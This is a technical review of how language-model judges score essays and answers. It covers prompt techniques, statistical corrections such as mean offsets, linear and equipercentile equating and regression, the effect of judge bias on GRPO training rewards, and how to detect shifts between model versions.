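Feedback works differently for human raters and model judges. If a trainer tells a person that an essay deserved a 3, the person can apply the lesson to the next essay. A judge can do so only if the correction is in its prompt or a developer has used it to change the model's weights. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes a common arrangement. A coordinator scored about nine personal statements from students, and the developers compared the model's scores with these, adjusted the prompt and ran the model again until the scores matched. The developers learned from the comparison and put what they learned into the prompt. Because they tuned the prompt to those nine statements, the final match is weak evidence of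 how well the judge would score new ones.

Fine-tuning makes what a judge learns permanent, but it also creates a new version of the judge, whose severity may have changed. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* adds that developers who want to use a fine-tuned model for several scoring tasks need to consider its limits.

A judge's lack of memory between items also has advantages. A developer can delete a misleading number, replace a bad example, and start every item from the same prompt, whereas a human marker cannot forget a colleague's score at will or return to the state of mind in which the session began. Developers can therefore easily test each technique on a judge before relying on it, by scoring the same work with and without the change.

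| Technique and its counterpart | Evidence on people | Evidence on judges | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about errors; warnings in the prompt | Less halo, but no gain in accuracy and sometimes a loss | Unreliable against anchors; can change severity | Do not rely on them |
| Frame-of-reference training; scored examples in the prompt | Usually more accurate; few studies of essay marking | Scores closer to human ones, but the last example can pull them | Use a small fixed set that covers the scale |
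| Frame-of-reference training; fine-tuning | As above | Promising, but few direct comparisons | Worth testing with enough scored work; recheck severity |
| Behaviour described at each level; detailed rubric | No clear advantage without training | Helps most when the judge can check the description | Use, but add examples |
| Shorter or longer scale; the same for judges | Panels about equally reliable on all three scales tested | 0–5 best on average, but not for every task or judge | Start with 0–5 and test it |
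| Independent marking; clean context for each item | Strong statistical argument | Removes the influence of other items, but not the model's repeated errors | Use by default |
| Reducing halo; a separate call for each criterion | Less halo does not mean more accuracy | Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16; accuracy of sub-scores untested | Use when sub-scores matter, and check their accuracy |
| Considering the opposite; prompted counter-arguments | Reduced anchoring in car experts | Only indirect evidence, from factual estimates | Unproven |

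## Correcting scores afterwards, and when correction matters

Even with good instructions, a judge may be too strict or use too little of the scale. If its errors are consistent, a developer can correct the finished scores without changing the judge. Whether this is worth doing depends on what the scores are for.

### Rankings and pass marks

A judge that takes 20 points off every essay still puts the essays in the right order. Someone who only wants the best essay, or the better of two chatbots, can ignore this error as long as the same judge scored everything and few scores reached the end of the scale. If one judge scored half the essays and a stricter judge scored the rest, the order will be wrong.

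Severity might also distort a ranking of the judges themselves. Developers often choose the judge with the highest weighted kappa, which falls when a judge is too strict, so a strict judge might rank higher once its scores are corrected. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on a random half of the Portuguese essays, subtracted it from the judge's scores on the other half, and ranked the 12 judges with and without the correction. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was only 0.029 on the kappa scale. Chance could easily have produced reversals of up to 0.107, so the test gives no evidence that severity leads developers to the wrong judge, though it would also have missed any reversal smaller than about 0.11.

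Pass/fail decisions are much more sensitive to scoring bias. In Sunkavalli's study, Nova Lite scored essays 148 points below the human reference on average. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, 56% of all essays passed on the human score but failed on the judge's, and 1% did the reverse. On one set of English essays, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6 and the second human rater's scores as the reference, the judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, compared with 4% for the first human rater.

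### Rewards compared within a group

Rewards for training a model fall between these two cases. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a judge scores each one. The software then converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. Suppose the judge's errors turn every score R into aR + b, where a is positive. The group mean becomes a × mean + b and the standard deviation becomes a × SD. As *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows, both a and b then cancel:

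[(aR + b) − (a × mean + b)] / (a × SD) = (R − mean) / SD

A constant shift or a uniform stretch therefore has no effect on training. The next table shows this for four answers that deserve scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and also includes some errors that do not cancel.

| Judge | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2, 3, 4, 5 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| One point too severe | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
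| Pulled halfway towards 3 | 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| The same, rounded to whole numbers | 3, 3, 4, 4 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| Two points too lenient, with a maximum of 5 | 4, 5, 5, 5 | −1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |
| Gives everything a 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Pulled a quarter of the way towards a different anchor for each answer (2, 5, 1, 5) | 2, 3.5, 3.25, 5 | −1.35, 0.06, −0.18, 1.47 |

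Using the same anchor for every answer does no harm here, because it shifts and compresses all the scores in the same way. In the last row, each answer came with a different earlier score, and the judge rates the third answer below the second. Training therefore discourages an answer worth 4 and slightly encourages one worth 3. *MO-GRPO* covers only uniform changes, and *SetGRPO* (2026) notes that distortions specific to individual answers may change the training updates.

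A model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score, however good they are. Scores near the maximum also leave little room to separate good answers from excellent ones. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), every answer scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in about 75% of groups. More detailed scoring can break some ties. When *ARBOR* (2026) added rubric scores to a reward for correct answers in training search agents, 32–42% of the previously tied groups showed some variation. Rubric totals can also tie, and *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a way to separate such answers by giving more weight to criteria that distinguish quality more sharply.

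Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. If one of N answers scores lower than the others, and the others all have the same score, its advantage is −√(N − 1), whether the gap is two points or a hundredth of a point. For 12 answers, that is −3.32. *ViRA* (2026) uses this case to argue for advantages that stay proportional to the differences between rewards, although a judge that compresses its scores would then weaken the training signal. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes, as a worst case, a similar problem with recommendations, where one person's vote out of 40 can count as much as a unanimous vote.

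Random errors therefore matter most when the answers in a group are nearly equal in quality. According to *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026), the judge's noise does damage when it is large relative to the true differences within the group. A judge that pulls its scores towards the middle shrinks those differences in the scores. If its noise stays the same size, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the noise along with the differences.

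The cancellation also fails if a developer adds up several scores before calculating the advantage. Suppose answer A deserves 5 for accuracy and 2 for style, while answer B deserves 2 and 4. A wins by 7 to 6. If the judge pulls its accuracy scores halfway towards 3, A gets 4 + 2 = 6 and B gets 2.5 + 4 = 6.5, so B wins. *MO-GRPO* avoids this by standardising each kind of reward separately before adding them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) takes a similar approach to criteria whose scores bunch together. For example, a text-similarity measure can give more than 0.9 both to an answer with one mistake and to an answer with ten.

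### Shifting, stretching and predicting

When the actual numbers matter, the developer needs a human-scored sample, a set of items that both people and the judge have scored. Suppose the human scores have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the judge's scores have a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the two correlate at 0.5. The judge is too lenient, and its scores are spread only half as widely as the human scores.

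The simplest correction is a mean offset, which here subtracts 0.6 from every score. Linear equating also stretches the scores until they have the same spread as the human ones:

corrected score = human mean + (human SD / judge SD) × (judge score − judge mean)

Each point above or below the judge's mean becomes two points, so a 4.2 stays at 4.2 and a 3.0 becomes 1.8. Regression instead predicts the human score for each item, and multiplies the stretch by the correlation:

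predicted score = human mean + correlation × (human SD / judge SD) × (judge score − judge mean)

The factor is now 0.5 × 2 = 1, so a 4.2 becomes 3.6 and a 3.0 becomes 2.4. Regression gives the same result as the offset here because the correlation of 0.5 cancels the doubling. With a correlation of 0.9, regression would turn 4.2 into 4.08 and 3.0 into 1.92, close to the results of linear equating.

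The table compares the methods. "Typical error" is the square root of the average squared difference from the human score. The last column assumes that the scores follow a bell curve.

| Method | 3.0 becomes | 4.2 becomes | Typical error | Share scoring 4 or more (people: 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 4.2 | 1.20 | 25% |
| Mean offset | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.04 | 5% |
| Linear equating | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.20 | 20% |
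| Regression | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.04 | 5% |

Linear equating doesn't change the typical error. It produces the right number of high scores but gives many of them to the wrong items, because a judge with a correlation of 0.5 often misjudges which items are good, and stretching its scores makes these errors larger. Regression keeps the errors small by predicting scores close to the mean, so it rarely predicts an outstanding score. In general, the typical error is the human SD × √(1 − r²) for regression and the human SD × √(2 × (1 − r)) for linear equating, where r is the correlation.

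Regression is therefore the better choice for estimating the score a person would have given a particular essay. Linear equating suits a school that wants the same proportion of top grades as before, or a company that wants to compare the distribution of this year's scores with last year's. An offset is enough when the spread of the judge's scores is about right or the sample is too small to estimate it.

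### Matching percentiles

A linear correction cannot fix errors that change along the scale, as when a judge is accurate on weak essays and too strict on good ones. Equipercentile equating instead replaces each of the judge's scores with the human score at the same percentile. Suppose a judge gives 20% of answers a 3, 50% a 4 and 30% a 5, while people give 20% a 2, 50% a 3 and 30% a 5. The judge's 3 becomes a 2, its 4 becomes a 3, and its 5 stays a 5. A straight line that maps 3 to 2 and 4 to 3 would turn the 5 into a 4.

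In real data, the blocks rarely line up so neatly. If a judge gives an 8 to 60% of answers, those answers cover a wide band of percentiles, and people would have given them many different scores. *ActTraitBench* (2026), a benchmark of models' personality traits, replaces the judge's score with the average human score in the matching band, so the answers that got an 8 remain tied.

Equipercentile equating can also make a poor judge look good. It matches the distribution of the judge's scores to that of the human scores without using which human score belongs to which item. Even random scores could be given the same distribution as the human scores this way, so a close match between the distributions is no evidence of accuracy.

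### Trials on new work

Sunkavalli compared these corrections on the Portuguese essays, fitting each one on a sample of human-scored essays and testing it on 400 others. The results are averages over 200 random splits.

| Correction, from 100 human-scored essays | Typical error, points out of 1,000 | Nova Lite: wrongly failed | Nova Lite: wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
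| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Most of the improvement came from the offset, and ten human-scored essays were enough to reduce the typical error to 167. Even after correction, Nova Lite put 26% of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. Most of the remaining error is disagreement about particular essays, which none of these methods can remove. Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the study should decide passes and fails without human help. Some of the disagreement must come from the human scores, since each essay had only one.

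Sunkavalli attributes the poor result for equipercentile equating to overfitting to accidental features of the sample. The study's other figures suggest a different explanation. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the judges' correlations with them average about 0.515. For these values, the formulas above give a typical error of 154 points for regression and 177 for a method that restores the full human spread. The reported errors are 154 for linear equating and 178 for equipercentile equating. So the method listed as linear equating was probably a regression, and most of the extra error from equipercentile equating comes from restoring the spread, which would add error even with a larger sample.

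This helps to explain why another comparison reached the opposite conclusion. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested 17 correction methods on five datasets with five-point scales. A version of equipercentile equating that updates after every human-scored item ranked first overall. It reduced the average error from about 0.77 points to 0.53 and raised the share of exact matches from about 42% to 55%. It led most clearly in matching the distribution of human scores, which is what equipercentile equating is designed to do. Another method had a slightly lower average error, at 0.52.

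The corrections did not improve the judges' ability to tell good answers from bad. The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 before and after. But they showed that part of the gap between cheap and expensive judges comes from how each uses the scale. Correction closed 84% of the gap in average error between the small model GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5, bringing them within 0.023 points of each other. The gains were smaller for most of the weaker models, and for one of them the gap grew.

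No method worked well on BiGGen Bench. Each item in that dataset has its own rubric, so a score of 3 means something different for each one, and a single conversion has to average over these meanings. Subasic and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each rubric or quality, which requires human scores for each.

How many human-scored items are needed depends on the method. An offset requires estimating one value and a straight line requires two, while equipercentile equating needs enough items at every score. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found linear rescaling unreliable with fewer than about 40 items, and reports better results from putting the same items in the judge's prompt as scored examples. In the tests by Subasic and colleagues, stopping after 100 items gave an error about 9% above the lowest reached at any point, compared with 5–6% after 200. Simple fixed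 limits worked better than automatic rules for deciding when to stop. For a single rubric, 100 to 200 human-scored items therefore seems a sensible target, with an offset as the fallback when only ten or twenty are available.

More elaborate corrections use more than the judge's final score. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) first combines a judge's sub-scores by regression, then matches the result to human percentiles. Unlike a conversion table, the regression can change the order of the answers, for instance by giving more weight to the sub-scores that best predict human ratings. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) deals with biases that affect only some answers, such as a judge's preference for text by models from its own family. A single offset would leave that preference in place, so the method corrects many overlapping groups at once, including some that nobody identified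 in advance. In tests on judges that choose between two answers, it reduced the biases and improved the judges' predictions.

### When raters score different work

A common way to correct human raters' scores is to standardise them within each rater, by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. A 70 from a rater with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 then counts the same as a 55 from a rater with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Raters usually share out the work, though, so their averages differ partly because they saw different essays. Standardising is fair if both raters received a random share of the essays, but if the second rater's pupils were weaker, it removes that difference from the scores.

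Standardising scores cannot change a ranking when one judge scores everything, but it is useful for combining scores from several judges. In a plain average, the judge whose scores vary most has the most influence on the order, even if it is the least accurate.

When work is not assigned to raters at random but some raters have scored the same pieces, the many-facet Rasch model can estimate each rater's severity and adjust for it. This adjustment also matters for language-model judges, because developers treat human scores as the reference. If the human raters who scored the sample were too strict, equating the judge's scores to theirs will make the judge equally strict.

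Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, used the model to correct ratings of news summaries published by OpenAI. Fifteen people had rated summaries of 639 articles on four qualities, each from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them language models. Among the language models, T5 had the highest average rating. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that strict raters, one of whom also kept to the middle of the scale, had marked down the model that now came first.

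The new order is tentative. The researchers fitted the model separately to each source because a joint version could not produce reliable estimates. The Rasch model has no natural zero, so results from separate runs are comparable only if something links their scales. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given, so a strict rater should have lowered every source's scores by a similar amount. The researchers call the analysis a proof of concept, but it is still a good reason to examine the human scores before using them to correct a judge.

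Related models can put a judge's results on a common scale. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a judge compares documents returned by the same search, which gives each document's rank only within that search. Adding the judge's answers to rubric questions made documents from different searches comparable, and the resulting scores agreed better with human grades. Rescaling the comparisons without the rubric did not produce a common scale.

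### Vignettes

Anchoring vignettes correct for differences in how people use a scale without needing a correct score for each person. Despite the name, they are unrelated to the anchoring effect. Gary King and colleagues introduced them in 2004 for surveys in different countries. Respondents rate both themselves and the fictional people described in the vignettes. In one of the original examples, Chinese respondents said they had more influence over their government than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed once the researchers compared each person's self-rating with their ratings of the vignettes.

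Suppose two people rate a vignette about someone with little influence and another about someone with a lot. The first person rates the vignettes 2 and 4, and their own influence 3. The second person rates the vignettes 3 and 5, and their own influence 4. Both place themselves between the two vignettes, so the correction treats their answers as equal. This assumes that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way, and that each person uses the scale for the vignettes as they do for themselves.

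A developer could apply the same idea to judges by choosing a weak and a strong essay, having every judge score both, and recording whether each new essay scores below, between or above them. No published study appears to have tested this as a way of correcting judges. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* comes closest, using answers known to be right or wrong to fix the ends of a judge's scale. Judges who hadn't seen the correct answer gave right answers an average score of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. When they saw it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60.

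The researchers used the second pair of averages to set the scale, but in the main experiment the judges rated answers without seeing the correct one. This probably breaks the second assumption, since a judge gives more extreme scores when it can see the correct answer. A proper vignette test would use the same prompt for the fixed essays and the new ones.

### Averaging repeated calls and several judges

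A judge's error on an essay has three parts: its overall severity, its particular disagreement about that essay, and random variation between calls. Averaging several calls reduces only the last part. In the Portuguese data, disagreement about particular essays has a standard deviation of about 59 points, and variation between calls about 43. For a judge that is 100 points too strict, the typical error from one call is:

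√(100² + 59² + 43²) ≈ 124 points

Averaging nine calls cuts the random part of the error to a third and the total error to 117 points. Unlimited calls would only bring the total to 116, whereas subtracting 100 points from a single call's score brings it to 73. The mean of the nine calls is nearly as wrong as any one of them, though it looks dependable because the calls agree well on average.

Averaging scores from different judges can also reduce the effect of their disagreements about particular essays, to the extent that those disagreements are independent. It does not remove shared severity, which the judges showed on the English essays. Liu and colleagues trained a small program to weight each judge's score for each item. Across 16 combinations of judges and datasets, this raised the average rank correlation with human scores by 0.039 over the best single judge, and it helped in 12 of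 the 16. The best way to combine judges varied with the task.

Statistics about consistency can mislead in a less obvious way. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten facts. Zhu built the answers from known facts and false or irrelevant sentences, so the correct verdict was certain in every case. The judge gave usable verdicts on 180 answers, and 4.72% of its yes-or-no decisions were wrong.

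Zhu then calculated KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently a test's items rank the people who take it. It was 0.5223 for the judge's decisions and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have had almost the same KR-20, so the value does not show how reliable the judge was. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

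With only one judge and one prompt, the calculation can separate differences between answers from differences between checklist items, but the judge's own errors are mixed into both. Repeating the call shows only how much the scores vary randomly between calls. To learn about the judge, a developer needs correct verdicts to compare with the judge's, or several wordings of the prompt to see how much its verdicts depend on the wording.

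Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones also revealed a bias that consistency statistics could not show. The judge accepted 10.4% of the facts missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting those lines might help more than any adjustment to the totals.

### Using the judge's probabilities

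Averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by probability, gives much of the benefit of averaging over many calls but needs only one. G-Eval, a method for scoring generated text, made this approach popular in 2023. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so G-Eval estimated them from 20 repeated answers.

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the benefit of the weighted mean depended on whether the judge wrote out its reasoning first. When the judge scored each response separately, leaving out the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for the weighted mean but only 1.4 points for the most likely score, because reasoning narrows the distribution used to calculate the mean. A slightly more cautious version of the mean, lowered when the distribution shows a risk of a much worse score, did marginally better.

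For yes-or-no criteria, the equivalent is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that a plain verdict throws away most of the information about which answers are better. The calculation has to include every way of writing each word, such as "Yes" and "YES", but a commercial provider may reveal only the 20 most likely tokens.

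Weighted means are especially useful as rewards because they break ties. If a judge's most likely score is 4 for all four answers, GRPO learns nothing from them. If the weighted means are 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3, the advantages are −1.18, −0.51, 0.17 and 1.52, about as large as if the answers were whole points apart. But GPT-4o's weighted mean broke ties correctly only about 72% of the time, so more than a quarter of such comparisons would push training in the wrong direction.

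A strict judge gives too much probability to low scores, so taking the weighted mean does not correct its severity. A developer still has to equate the means to human scores. Subasic and colleagues also tried equating each judge's full set of probabilities. This brought the distribution slightly closer to the human one than equating single scores did, but did not reduce the average error.

### Checking and correcting a new version

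A correction is specific to one version of a judge. One fitted to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not have removed the 133-point drop under version 4.6. Sunkavalli found that fitting a new offset on 100 human-scored essays removed the drop almost completely on average. In any single case, the remaining error would usually be within 13 points.

Detecting such a change takes far fewer essays. The developer scores the same essays with both versions and calculates the difference for each one. Differences in quality between the essays drop out, and the test compares the average difference with its uncertainty:

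t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of essays)

With 20 essays, the t statistic usually has to exceed about 2.1 for a shift to count as a real change. If the differences have a standard deviation of 50 points, a shift of 71 points gives a t of 6.4, well above that threshold. A shift of 19 points gives only 1.7 with 20 essays, but 3.8 with 100. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect each of the four larger version shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, needed about 100 essays.

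These essays do not need human scores, and the developer can save the old version's scores in case the provider withdraws that version. As a stopgap, the developer can use the saved scores to equate the new judge to the old one. This keeps results comparable from one year to the next, but it preserves whatever errors the old judge had.

Tracking agreement with human scores is a weaker check, and it requires human-scored essays. A fall in weighted kappa revealed the 133-point shift 77% of the time with 20 essays and 93% with 50.

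If a company expects to change judges often, it can plan its human-scored sample accordingly. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) describes a sample for putting successive judges' ratings of conversations on one human scale. To test it fairly, the researchers chose the conversations without using scores from the judge they would later correct, because a sample that suits one judge may not suit the next.
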